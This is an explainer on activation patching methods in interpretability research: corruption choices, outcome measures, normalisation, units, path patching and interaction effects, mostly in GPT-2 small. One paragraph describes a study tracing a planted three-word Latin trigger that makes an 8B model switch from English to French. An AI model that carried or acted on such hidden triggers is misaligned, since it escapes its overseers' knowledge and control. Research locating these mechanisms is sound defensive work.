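Zhang and Nanda compared replacing the subject with adding noise on several tasks. For factual recall, they ran GPT-2 XL on 145 matched pairs of prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Kinkakuji Temple in Kyoto. They either replaced the subject or added noise as strong as Meng and colleagues', then restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but a peak was hard to see with replacement. When they varied the number of adjacent layers restored, the peak was two to five times as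 high with noise as with replacement.

That doesn't prove that noise exaggerates the effects. A prompt with "Kinkakuji Temple" still indicates that the subject is a landmark, while heavy noise can hide this too, so the restored layers have more information to recover. Moreover, replacement gave the sharper peak on addition and subtraction in GPT-J, by a factor of up to four, and the two methods nearly agreed on multiplication.

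The IOI results are better evidence of a fault in the noise. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the subject in 500 prompts and restored one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across all heads.

| Corruption | Measure | Heads with a positive effect | Heads with a negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
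| Replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Every head in the table belongs to Wang and colleagues' circuit, but the effect of head 0.10 has the wrong sign. This head is a duplicate-token head that helps with the task on clean prompts. It is in the first layer, so it receives the noisy vectors directly, and Zhang and Nanda found that its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

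Noise also disturbed heads much later in the model. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After a replacement, the pattern was the same with the names' roles exchanged. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads together recovered all of the lost logit difference after a replacement but only about half after noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that did not occur in training, but they call their evidence tentative. They recommend replacement wherever a suitable token exists.

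In a later check on a larger model, the two methods mostly agreed, with one large exception. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a three-word Latin trigger that makes it switch from English to French. They corrupted the trigger either with noise or with common English words such as "the" and "of", on 30 prompts with five random draws each. Then they restored the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the share of the effect recovered differed between the two methods by no more than about 3 percentage points. At layer 3, it was 1% with noise and 47% with common words.

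Kulumba and colleagues say the gap at layer 3 arises because heads in layers 4 to 7 still have to gather information from the other trigger tokens, and noise leaves them nothing usable. They also argue that noise inflates the scores by widening the gap between the clean and corrupted outputs, but their own figures don't support this. The median corrupted logit difference was −0.9 with noise and −2.4 with common words, so noise left the output closer to the clean median of 5.5. In any case, a wider gap would lower a score that has the gap as its denominator.

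The amount of noise also matters, because each amplitude in effect defines a different corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied the amplitude from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small and found that the set of selected components changed with it.

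### Outcome measures

The outcome measure Y turns the model's output into one number. Let z be the logit the model gives a token and p the token's probability. In the table, r is the right answer, w is the wrong answer, and the sums run over all tokens t in the vocabulary.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Probability | p(r) = exp z(r) / Σ exp z(t) |
| Probability ratio | p(r) / p(w) |
| Log-probability | log p(r) = z(r) − log Σ exp z(t) |
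| Logit difference | z(r) − z(w) |
| KL divergence from the clean run | Σ p_clean(t) log [p_clean(t) / p(t)] |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the whole output distribution is from that of the clean run. It is zero for the clean run, and a successful restoring patch lowers it.

The logit difference is also the logarithm of the probability ratio, because subtracting log p(w) from log p(r) cancels the sum over the vocabulary. In Vig and colleagues' example, the probability ratios of "he" to "she", about 0.14 and 13.1, correspond to logit differences of about −2.0 and 2.6. For a single pair of prompts and one direction of patching, the two measures always rank components in the same order. Their averages over many prompts can rank components differently, because a few very large ratios can dominate the average ratio.

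To compare scores across prompts, researchers often divide by the total effect:

normalised score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

For a restoring patch, the score is PIE/TE, which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean value. For a corrupting patch, the same formula gives PDE/TE, the share of the total effect that survives. Subtracting this from one gives TIE/TE, the share that the patch removes. In the toy model from the first section, the total effect is 6, so the PIE of 2 becomes 0.33 and the TIE of 5 becomes 0.83. The score can also fall below 0 or rise above 1.

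### One patch, five measures

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens: the right name, the wrong name and some other word. On the corrupted prompt their logits are 2, 1 and 3. A restoring patch adds 2 to the logits of both names, giving 4, 3 and 3. On the clean prompt the logits are 4, 1 and 3.

| Measure | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right name | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
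| Log-probability of the right name | −0.35 | −1.41 | −0.55 | 0.81 |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 0 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Probability ratio | 20.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Logit difference | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This component recovers most of the behaviour when measured by probability, log-probability or KL divergence, but contributes nothing when measured by probability ratio or logit difference. It makes names more likely in general, which is part of what the model needs for the right answer, but it does not help the model choose between the two names. The logit difference is the better measure if the researcher wants to explain that choice, but it would miss the component entirely if the researcher wants to explain why the model outputs a name at all.

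Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference for most work, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. Apart from the final normalisation, the logit difference is a linear function of the residual stream, so an addition of a given size changes it by about the same amount whatever its starting value. Probability lacks this property. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Log-probability has a similar problem near its maximum, because it can increase almost no further when a model is already confident.

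Accuracy and rank are even cruder because they change only when the output crosses a threshold. If several components each supply part of the answer, only the one that happens to push the output across the threshold shows an effect.

Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the right answer's average probability in the corrupted run was only 0.03. A harmful head could therefore lower it by at most 0.03, and their cutoff for detection was a fall of about 0.027. Negative name mover 11.10 lowered it by 0.022 and went undetected. With three unrelated names, the right answer's probability started at 0.0005, and neither negative name mover could be detected from its effect on probability, though both could still be detected from their effect on the logit difference. This problem particularly affects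 restoring patches, because a corrupting patch starts from the clean run, where the right answer had a probability of about 0.48, so removing a harmful head has room to raise it.

The outcome measure can change which token seems to matter. On the factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda compared the summed MLP effects at the last token of the subject with those at its middle tokens. The table gives the last-token sum divided by the middle-token sum.

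| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the prompt is corrupted with noise and the outcome is measured by probability, as in the original causal tracing, the last token has the largest indirect effect. If the outcome is measured by logit difference instead, the largest effect is at the middle tokens.

One weakness of the logit difference is that it also rises when the wrong answer gets less likely. After a name swap, the model strongly favours the wrong name. Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. A patch that breaks the model so that it gives both names the same logit raises the difference to 0, for a normalised score of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the separate logits or log-probabilities to catch this. They also suggest always computing several measures,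 since this takes little extra compute once the model has run.

### When the denominator is too small

The normalised score becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted outputs are close together, which happens if the model fails on the clean prompt or if the corruption barely changes the output. Suppose a patch adds 0.1 to the logit difference on each of two pairs, and the total effect is 4 on one pair and 0.05 on the other. The normalised scores are 0.025 and 2, and their average is about 1, which would mean that the component restores the behaviour completely. Dividing the average effect by the average total effect instead gives 0.1/2.025, or about 0.05.

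Averaging before dividing also keeps the components' ranking by raw effect, as long as the average total effect is positive, because every component's effect is divided by the same number. Dividing pair by pair can change the ranking, because the pairs with the smallest total effects get the most weight.

Zhang and Nanda found a related problem with a measure, taken from earlier work on arithmetic, that divides the change in the right answer's probability by that probability in the corrupted run. The corrupted-run probability is usually tiny after a replacement, so dividing by it magnified the differences between layers and produced an extremely sharp peak. Vig and colleagues' relative effects also divide by the corrupted-run value, so they carry the same risk.

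Some recent work excludes the worst pairs. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters in words, keeps a pair only if the clean score is above 0 and exceeds the corrupted score by more than 0.5. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which traces how a model arrives at a numerical estimate, instead averages over ten draws of noise and clips extreme scores to the 5th and 95th percentiles. Filtering leaves the remaining scores unchanged, but they describe only the prompts on which the model succeeds and the corruption works. Clipping keeps every pair, but the clipped values no longer equal PIE/TE.

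### What to report

Another researcher can reproduce a score only if the write-up specifies every choice above. The table lists these choices, with Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiment as an example.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and clean prompts | GPT-2 small; 500 sentences from Wang and colleagues' templates, with single-token names |
| Corruption | Replace the second mention of the subject with the other name, or add noise to its embedding |
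| Noise level | Three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings |
| Patch | The output of one head at all token positions, from the clean run into the corrupted run |
| Outcome measure | Logit of the indirect object minus logit of the subject, at the end of the prompt |
| Normalisation | Divide by the clean value minus the corrupted value |
| Cutoff | Two standard deviations from the mean over all heads |

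A full account also includes the number of noise draws, any rule for dropping or clipping pairs, and whether scores were normalised before or after averaging. The average clean and corrupted values of Y are useful too, because readers can use them to convert a normalised score back into logits and see how large the total effect was.

Describing the prompts is rarely enough, since a word like "swapped" can have two meanings, so publishing the pairs themselves is safer. MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods, for example, supplies a corrupted counterpart for every input. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), it keeps the pairing fixed so that everyone evaluates on the same contrasts.

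## Choosing the component and the route its effect may take

The prompt pair and the outcome measure determine the contrast, but a researcher must also choose what to overwrite and where the change can spread. A patch can replace a single number or a vector that carries everything the model has computed so far. The researcher can let the change spread through all later layers or confine it to one connection. Confining the change can raise the same attention head's score from 0 to 2 on the same prompts.

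### The units in use

| Unit | What a patch overwrites at each token | Number in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after a layer | 768 numbers | 12 |
| Attention output or MLP output of a layer | 768 numbers | 24 |
| Attention head | 64 numbers | 144 |
| MLP neuron | 1 number | 36,864 |
| Learned feature | 1 number, the strength of one direction | As many as the researcher trains |
| Subspace | The coordinates along one or more chosen directions | Unlimited |
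| Edge | One component's contribution to the input of one later component | 9,504 between heads alone |

In this literature, "neuron" can mean a hidden unit of an MLP, as in the table, or any single coordinate of a layer's vector. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per layer in the first sense and 768 in the second.

The whole residual stream is a poor unit for a ranking. Mueller and colleagues point out that it is a causal bottleneck, because all the information in the model has to pass through it. If researchers replace the stream after some layer, at every token, with its values from the other prompt, the later layers compute exactly what they would have computed on that prompt. The PIE and the TIE then both equal the total effect for every layer. To get scores that differ between layers, researchers patch the stream at one token, or patch only what a layer's attention or MLP adds to it.

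Heads and neurons are small enough to tell apart and few enough to test one by one, but most are polysemantic, meaning that one unit responds to several unrelated things. A neuron might be active for capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Its score on an agreement task would be correct, but the researcher could not tell from it which of those roles mattered.

### Learned features and their error terms

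A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that tries to split an activation vector into parts with one meaning each. For an activation h, it gives

h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

where each v is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of that feature on the current input, b is a constant, and ε is whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Only a few of the f values are nonzero on any one input. Patching feature i replaces fᵢ with its value on the other prompt and leaves the rest of the sum alone, so the activation moves only along vᵢ.

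The error term has to stay in the sum because, without it, the model would run on an imperfect copy of its activations and its output would change before any patching. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives the error term its own score alongside the features. In the paper's autoencoders for Pythia-70M, the errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

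Marks and colleagues compared features with neurons on subject–verb agreement, where a model must choose "is" or "are" to match a subject. They ranked the units of each kind by an indirect effect estimated from gradients, kept the top units, and set the others to their average values. Fewer than 100 feature nodes recovered most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons recovered only half. But some of the feature nodes were error terms, each a vector of 512 numbers in this model, and the researchers acknowledge that an error term can't be fairly compared with a neuron. Removing the residual stream's error terms severely reduced the best achievable performance, while removing only those of the attention and MLP layers reduced it less.

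### Why units of different size need separate rankings

The same problem affects any list that mixes components of different sizes. Suppose one head has an effect of 1 on the logit difference, and 100 neurons in one MLP have an effect of 0.05 each, with no interactions. The ranking puts the head far above the neurons, although the MLP as a whole has an effect of 5.

Dividing each effect by the component's size doesn't help. The head's output has 64 numbers, so its effect per number is about 0.016, which ranks it below all 100 neurons. Neither ranking describes the model, because the undivided effect favours large units and the effect per number penalises a head for dimensions it may not use on this task.

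Adding up the scores of small units does not replace scoring the larger unit they form. With corrupting patches, for example, the sum would miss any two neurons that can each produce the behaviour alone. Mueller and colleagues advise against summing gradient-based neuron scores for similar reasons. It is safer to rank heads against heads and neurons against neurons, and to patch a group jointly to measure its importance.

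### One token position or all of them

Each of these units has an activation at every token, so a researcher can patch a head at one position or at all positions. Patching all positions measures the effect of the whole head, while patching one at a time shows the positions where that effect arises, such as the second "John" for a duplicate-token head.

Scores for separate positions can be averaged over prompts only if the positions correspond. Marks and colleagues kept positions separate when their sentences followed a template, and otherwise summed each node's effects over positions before averaging. Summing can hide effects that cancel, such as +1 at one token and −1 at another.

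The architecture fixes some position scores. In a model that reads from left to right, activations before the first token that differs between the prompts are identical in both, so patching them must give exactly 0. Patching the output of the last layer at any token except the final one must also give 0, because the model predicts from the final token's vector alone. A nonzero score in either case means the script has a bug. If the prompts differ in a single token, the residual stream at that token carries the entire total effect before the first layer. After the last layer, the final token carries all of it, and a map of the scores at the layers in between shows where the information moves.

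### Neurons in subject–verb agreement

Position may explain part of a well-known result from neuron-level patching. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues switched the subject of a sentence between singular and plural. They set one neuron at a time to its value on the changed prompt and measured the relative change in the ratio of the wrong verb form's probability to the right one's. They sampled 300 prompts for each sentence structure and averaged the effects of the top 5% of neurons in each layer.

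In GPT-2, the effects followed two patterns across layers. When the verb came directly after the subject ("The athlete confuses"), the effects grew steadily towards the top layers. When anything separated them, even one adverb ("The kids gently admire"), the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to 0 at the top. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that the model has two mechanisms for agreement, one of which works only when subject and verb are adjacent.

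The shape of the curves suggests a simpler reason for the difference at the top. If the patch is at the subject's token and the verb comes next, the model predicts the verb from that token, so a change in the top layers directly affects the prediction. With an adverb in between, the model predicts the verb from the adverb's token, and a change to the subject's token in the last layer can't reach the prediction. This would also explain why XLNet, another model in the study, showed the second pattern for every structure. XLNet predicts a word from a placeholder at that word's own position, so it never predicts the verb from the subject's token. Finlayson and colleagues instead attribute XLNet's pattern to its training on many word orders.

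Adjacent and separated verbs still differ, because when words come between the subject and the verb, attention has to carry the subject's number to a later token. Marks and colleagues found features in Pythia-70M that mark the boundary of an intervening phrase and help with this. The circuits they found for adjacent and separated verbs overlapped less than those for two kinds of separated verb.

Attention heads gave much less orderly results than neurons. Under the same change of grammatical number, the head effects in GPT-2 small were split about evenly between positive and negative, summed to nearly 0 for most structures, and followed no consistent trend. Finlayson and colleagues suspected noise. The inconsistency across structures supports this, but the near-zero sums are weak evidence because heads with opposing effects would also produce them.

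Model size also affects the scores. In larger versions of GPT-2, the highest neuron effects in each layer were lower, and they were spread over more layers. A neuron's score therefore depends on how many other neurons perform the same function, which makes raw scores hard to compare between models of different sizes.

### Layers, then neurons, in arithmetic

Patching every neuron in a model with billions of parameters takes a lot of compute. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, instead patched the complete attention or MLP output of one layer at one token. They mainly studied GPT-J, using questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?", and took the replacement activations from the same question with other numbers.

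The effects were largest in the first MLP at the two numbers and, at the last token, in the attention of layers 11–18 and the MLPs around layer 20. Stolfo and colleagues proposed that attention brings the numbers to the end of the question and the late MLPs compute the answer. To test this, they used pairs of questions with different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that carries the numbers should still have an effect on such pairs, but one that carries only the result should not. The late MLPs' share of the summed effects of all MLPs (on a logarithmic scale) fell from 40.2% to 4.4%, while attention still mattered most in nearly the same layers.

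Scores for whole layers can't show whether two tasks use the same parts of a layer. To check this, Stolfo and colleagues scored each of the 4,096 coordinates of the MLP output at layer 19 and compared the top 400 across tasks. Two random rankings would share, on average, 9.8% of their top 400 coordinates.

| Tasks compared | Shared among the top 400 |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic with digits and arithmetic with number words | 50% |
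| Arithmetic and retrieving a number from the prompt | 22–23% |
| Arithmetic and recalling a fact | 9–10% |

They take the low overlaps as support for separate circuits. For facts, though, the late MLPs accounted for only 4.2% of the summed effects. With effects that small, noise may determine much of the ranking, and a noisy ranking would also overlap with any other at about chance level. The comparison between digits and number words doesn't have this weakness. Neither stage of the study separated individual heads, so the results don't show which heads move the numbers.

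### What the 2026 survey recommends

Mueller and colleagues choose the unit by the purpose of the study.

| Purpose | Recommended starting point | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a behaviour without a prior hypothesis | Learned features | Someone has to train and label them, and they may not match what the model uses |
| Test a specific hypothesis about a mechanism | Subspaces that an optimiser fits to contrasting prompts | The researcher must guess the mechanism first |
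| Find a place to edit or steer | Whole layers or their attention and MLP outputs, then heads or neurons | Coarse units carry much besides the target |

Most indirect-effect rankings so far have used attention heads and neurons as their units, but these aren't the first choice in any of the survey's worked examples. The survey reserves them for small models with interpretable parts, and for cases where a good autoencoder is unavailable or requires too much compute. Training an autoencoder can take more than a day on a single A100 chip, even for a model with under a billion parameters, and a full study needs one per layer.

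The survey's recommendations are judgements based on limited evidence, and it calls them hypotheses. Marks and colleagues tested a classifier that had learned to rely on gender when predicting professions. Removing learned features raised its accuracy on balanced data from 61.9% to 88.5%, while removing neurons raised it to 75.5%. However, the survey cites a 2025 comparison in which directions found with labelled data were much better than autoencoder features for steering a model's behaviour.

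### Which routes the effect may take

Once the unit is fixed, the experimenter decides how far the change may travel.

| Score | What the experimenter changes | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary indirect effect (PIE or TIE) | The component's output | Everything later recomputes |
| Direct-to-output effect | The component's contribution to the final residual stream | Later components keep their old values |
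| Edge effect | The component's contribution to one receiver's input | Only the receiver and what follows it recompute |
| Single-path effect | The contribution along one chain of components | Only the chain recomputes |

Path patching measures the edge effect. Wang and colleagues introduced it for the indirect object task in 2022, with a head as the sender and one or more later heads as receivers. In its corrupting form it works as follows:

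1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt, and record all activations from both runs.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender set to its corrupted value. Hold every other head at its clean value so that the change can't spread through it, and record the input that now arrives at the receiver.
3. Run the clean prompt once more with the sender back at its clean value. Give the receiver the recorded input, let everything after it compute as usual, and read the outcome.

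The score is the clean outcome minus this last outcome. If the receiver is the output, the second step already gives this outcome, and the score is a direct-to-output effect. For other receivers, the method takes four runs (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025, *IPE*). All edges for a prompt pair share the first two runs, so scoring the 9,504 edges between heads in GPT-2 small takes 19,010 runs, compared with 146 for corrupting each head once.

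Wang and colleagues used the method to work backwards from the output. They first took the output as the receiver and found the name movers. Next they used the name movers' queries, the part of a head's input that determines where it attends, as receivers and found the S-inhibition heads. With the S-inhibition heads as receivers, they then found the heads that detect the repeated name.

The paths that an edge includes depend on which components the experimenter freezes. Wang and colleagues let the MLPs recompute in the second step, so their edge from one head to another includes paths through the MLPs in between. With the MLPs frozen, the same edge includes only what the first head passes through the residual stream. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) generalised the technique to any set of paths, which requires the researcher to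 specify the paths. The available edges also depend on the architecture. GPT-2 has an edge from a head to the MLP in the same layer, but GPT-J does not, because its attention and MLP in the same layer read the same input.

### A head whose two effects cancel

Suppose on the clean prompt, head A directly adds 2 to the logit difference. A later head B reads A's output and subtracts 2 in response. The rest of the model contributes 3. On the corrupted prompt, all three contributions are 0. The table starts from the clean prompt.

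| Patch | A, direct | B | Rest | Logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −2 | 3 | 3 | |
| Corrupt A, and let everything recompute | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Corrupt only the edge from A to the output | 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Corrupt only the edge from A to B | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | −2 |

A's ordinary score is 0, and patching in the other direction doesn't reveal the problem either. Restoring A in the corrupted run adds 2 directly and subtracts 2 through B, so the PIE is also 0. The two edge scores are large but sum to 0. This sum matches A's own score only because the example is linear. In a real model, interactions can make the sum of the edge scores differ from the head's own score.

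A score of 0 is correct if the question is what happens when A alone changes. But if someone used this score to draw a diagram of how the model reaches its answer, they would leave out A, which has two strong connections. The score would also mislead anyone who planned to remove B, since A's effect would then be 2. The indirect object circuit has heads in the order this arrangement requires, because the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 come after name mover 9.9.

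### From edges to single paths

An edge score still mixes several routes. After the receiver changes, its new output travels to the final prediction through every later component that reads it. To isolate one route, Brunello and colleagues pass on only the change that each component on a chain causes in the next. For a chain from a to b to c, with f for what a component computes, s for its clean input and s' for its corrupted input, the changes are

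Δa = f_a(s'_a) − f_a(s_a)

Δb = f_b(s_b + Δa) − f_b(s_b)

Δc = f_c(s_c + Δb) − f_c(s_c)

and the last change goes straight to the output. Nothing off the chain responds.

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so the search starts at the output and extends a path backwards only while its score stays above a threshold. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, it recovered 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of the edges. It did much worse than ordinary edge patching on the same task in Qwen-2.5, which has more layers. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search covered too few edges in that model.

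A search that uses a threshold can also miss heads whose effects cancel. If two earlier heads push a later head in opposite directions, the later head's output may not change between the prompts. Its path to the output then scores 0, and the search stops before it reaches either earlier head.

### Directions that are normally inactive

Subspaces raise a different question about routes, because a patch can create one that the model does not normally use. To patch a single direction v of length 1, the experimenter changes the activation h only along v:

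h_new = h + (v·h' − v·h) v

where h' is the activation on the other prompt. In distributed alignment search, an optimiser looks for the directions whose patches change the output as a hypothesis predicts. For example, changing a "carry the one" variable in an addition should turn an answer of 21 into 11. Since the optimiser selects for a strong effect, it may find a direction that has one for the wrong reason.

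Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described such a case in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* For a simple example, let a layer consist of three numbers, (c, 0, c), where c is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and let the output be twice the second number plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0, so the difference in output between the two prompts comes entirely from the third.

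Restoring the direction halfway between the first two numbers, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, in the corrupted run changes the layer to (½, ½, 0) and the output to 1, its full clean value. Because the ignored first number differs between the runs, the patch makes the second number nonzero, when it would otherwise have stayed at 0. Restoring the first two numbers completely gives (1, 0, 0) and an output of 0, so this larger patch has no effect, even though the smaller one fully restored the output.

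"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" reports the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Patching a direction in the layer-8 MLP had a strong effect, although patching the entire MLP had little. The paper also connects this pattern to fact editing, where a change to a layer's weights can work through a similar direction. This would help explain why edits succeed at layers where causal tracing finds little effect.

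In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the definition of an illusion also covers reasonable explanations. They attributed the cases found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated.

A second small network illustrates the objection. Let a layer hold two variables, (a, b), and let the output be a + b. One prompt gives (1, 0) and the other gives (0, 1). Patching a from the second prompt into the first gives (0, 0), and the output falls from 1 to 0, which is the right result for changing a alone. But the later layer reads only the sum, which is the same on both prompts. The difference, a − b, varies between prompts but doesn't affect the output. So a combines an ignored direction (the difference) with an inactive one (the sum), just as v did. As before, patching the whole layer changes nothing,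 so comparing the two patches would raise a false alarm here.

Testing more prompts can distinguish the two networks. If some prompts change a but not b, the sum in the second network varies, which shows that the network normally uses the direction that seemed inactive. In the first network, the second number stays at 0 on every input. When a learned direction has a strong effect but the whole component has a weak one, that is therefore a reason to test more prompts before accepting or discarding the direction.

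## Choosing whether to restore or to corrupt

A researcher must also choose which run to patch a component into. Restoring it in the corrupted run gives its PIE, and corrupting it in the clean run gives its TIE. The two measures can rank the same component very differently. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues scored the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, S-inhibition head 8.6 ranked first by TIE and 133rd by PIE on the same 1,000 pairs of prompts.

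### Two components, three arrangements

The disagreement already appears in the earlier example of two components, A and B, where either one is enough to produce a behaviour or both are needed. Both are 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one, neither affects the other, and nothing else affects the behaviour. The four runs used to score A therefore cover every combination of their values.

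| | A, B | Either is enough | Both are needed | Each adds half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted run, A restored | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Clean run, A corrupted | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Corrupted run | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **PIE of A** | | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| **TIE of A** | | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| **INT of A** | | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Written as formulas, the three outcomes are A + B − AB, AB, and (A + B)/2. The INT is the coefficient of AB.

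B gets the same scores as A, so when either component is enough, the two PIEs sum to 2, twice the total effect, and the two TIEs sum to 0. When both are needed, the PIEs sum to 0 and the TIEs sum to 2. The scores divide the total effect between the components only in the additive case, so in general a PIE or a TIE isn't a component's share of the behaviour.

The total effect is the sum of the PIE, the PDE and the INT, so choosing a direction also means choosing whether to count the interaction as part of the component's effect. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) describes the question behind the convention that counts it. Suppose giving up smoking prevents heart attacks, partly by lowering blood pressure. Robins and Greenland asked what fraction of the benefit would remain if blood pressure had stayed the same. That fraction is PDE/TE, and the rest of the total effect,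 including the interaction, is the TIE. The PIE instead measures how much a smoker would gain from the lower blood pressure alone.

### What each patch tests

Heimersheim and Nanda use restoring patches to test whether a component is sufficient for the behaviour and corrupting patches to test whether it is necessary. As the table shows, neither result implies the other.

They illustrate this with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words.

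Corrupting the head, the neuron or the embedding of either word breaks the behaviour, so corruption identifies the whole circuit. Restoration identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head supplies "Nobel" but not "Peace", and restoring the embedding of "Peace" leaves "Nobel" missing. Restoring the neuron works because its clean activation was computed with both words present. A restored activation includes the results of all the clean computation before it, which gives late components an advantage in a PIE ranking.

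Heimersheim and Nanda associate the case where both components are needed with serial dependence, in which a later component, B, relies on an earlier one, A. Under serial dependence, restoring A and corrupting A give different scores only if B also needs something that restoring A does not supply, as the neuron needs "Peace". If A's output is B's only input and B alone determines the answer, restoring A also restores B and corrupting A also corrupts B, so both scores are 1.

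The corrupted prompt determines what information is missing from the run. If it keeps "Peace" and replaces only "Nobel", restoring the head alone brings back "Prize", and the head's PIE rises from zero to the total effect. This is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploration. Restoring patches tend to detect too little and corrupting patches too much, and a narrow change reduces both problems.

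### Why the residual stream creates interactions

Real components rarely follow such simple rules, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that any component in a transformer can have the same problem. The residual stream that enters a layer feeds the component and also flows past it to later layers. This makes the stream a "recanting witness", the causal inference term for a variable that lies both on the path under study and on a route around it. To isolate the path, the component would have to receive the stream's clean value while the corrupted value flows around it, and no single prompt produces both. A patch can force this combination, but later layers still read only the sum of the two signals.

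The INT compares the effect of the same change in two contexts:

INT = [Y(x) − Y(x, M(x'))] − [Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x')]

The left bracket is the component's effect when the bypass is clean (the TIE), and the right bracket is its effect when the bypass is corrupted (the PIE). The INT is the difference between these two effects.

Its size depends on how later layers respond to the stream. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and δ_B the change in its bypass. Let Ψ(z) be the outcome as a function of the stream z to which both contribute, and z' the value of that stream on the corrupted prompt. The four runs then evaluate Ψ at the corners of a parallelogram:

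Y(x') = Ψ(z')

Y(x', M(x)) = Ψ(z' + δ_M)

Y(x, M(x')) = Ψ(z' + δ_B)

Y(x) = Ψ(z' + δ_M + δ_B)

The PIE is the change in Ψ from a step of δ_M that starts at z'. The TIE is the change from the same step starting at z' + δ_B. If the slope of Ψ along δ_M is the same in both places, the two scores are equal. If the slope changes between them, they can differ. Second derivatives measure how a slope changes, and averaging them over the parallelogram gives

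INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the average of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ. This leads to a bound:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (largest curvature of Ψ in the parallelogram)

For example, let the stream be a single number with Ψ(z) = z², z' = 0, δ_M = 2 and δ_B = 3. The four runs give 0, 4, 9 and 25. The PIE is 4, the TIE is 25 − 9 = 16, and the INT is 12. The second derivative of z² is 2 everywhere, so the formula also gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12.

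The sign of INT depends on which way the response bends. Suppose δ_M and δ_B are both 1 and z' is 0. The function max(0, z − 1) stays at 0 until the stream reaches 1 and then rises, so it bends upwards. It reproduces the column of the table where both components are needed. The function min(z, 1) rises to 1 and then stays flat, so it bends downwards and reproduces the column where either component is enough. An S-shaped response bends both ways, so a component can have a positive INT on one pair of prompts and a negative INT on another. The signs reverse if the component and its bypass push the stream in opposite directions.

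To test the effect of distance, Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched activation of each of six heads in the indirect object circuit from its clean value to its corrupted one. The size of the INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance. The INT was negative for name mover 9.9 and positive for S-inhibition head 8.6.

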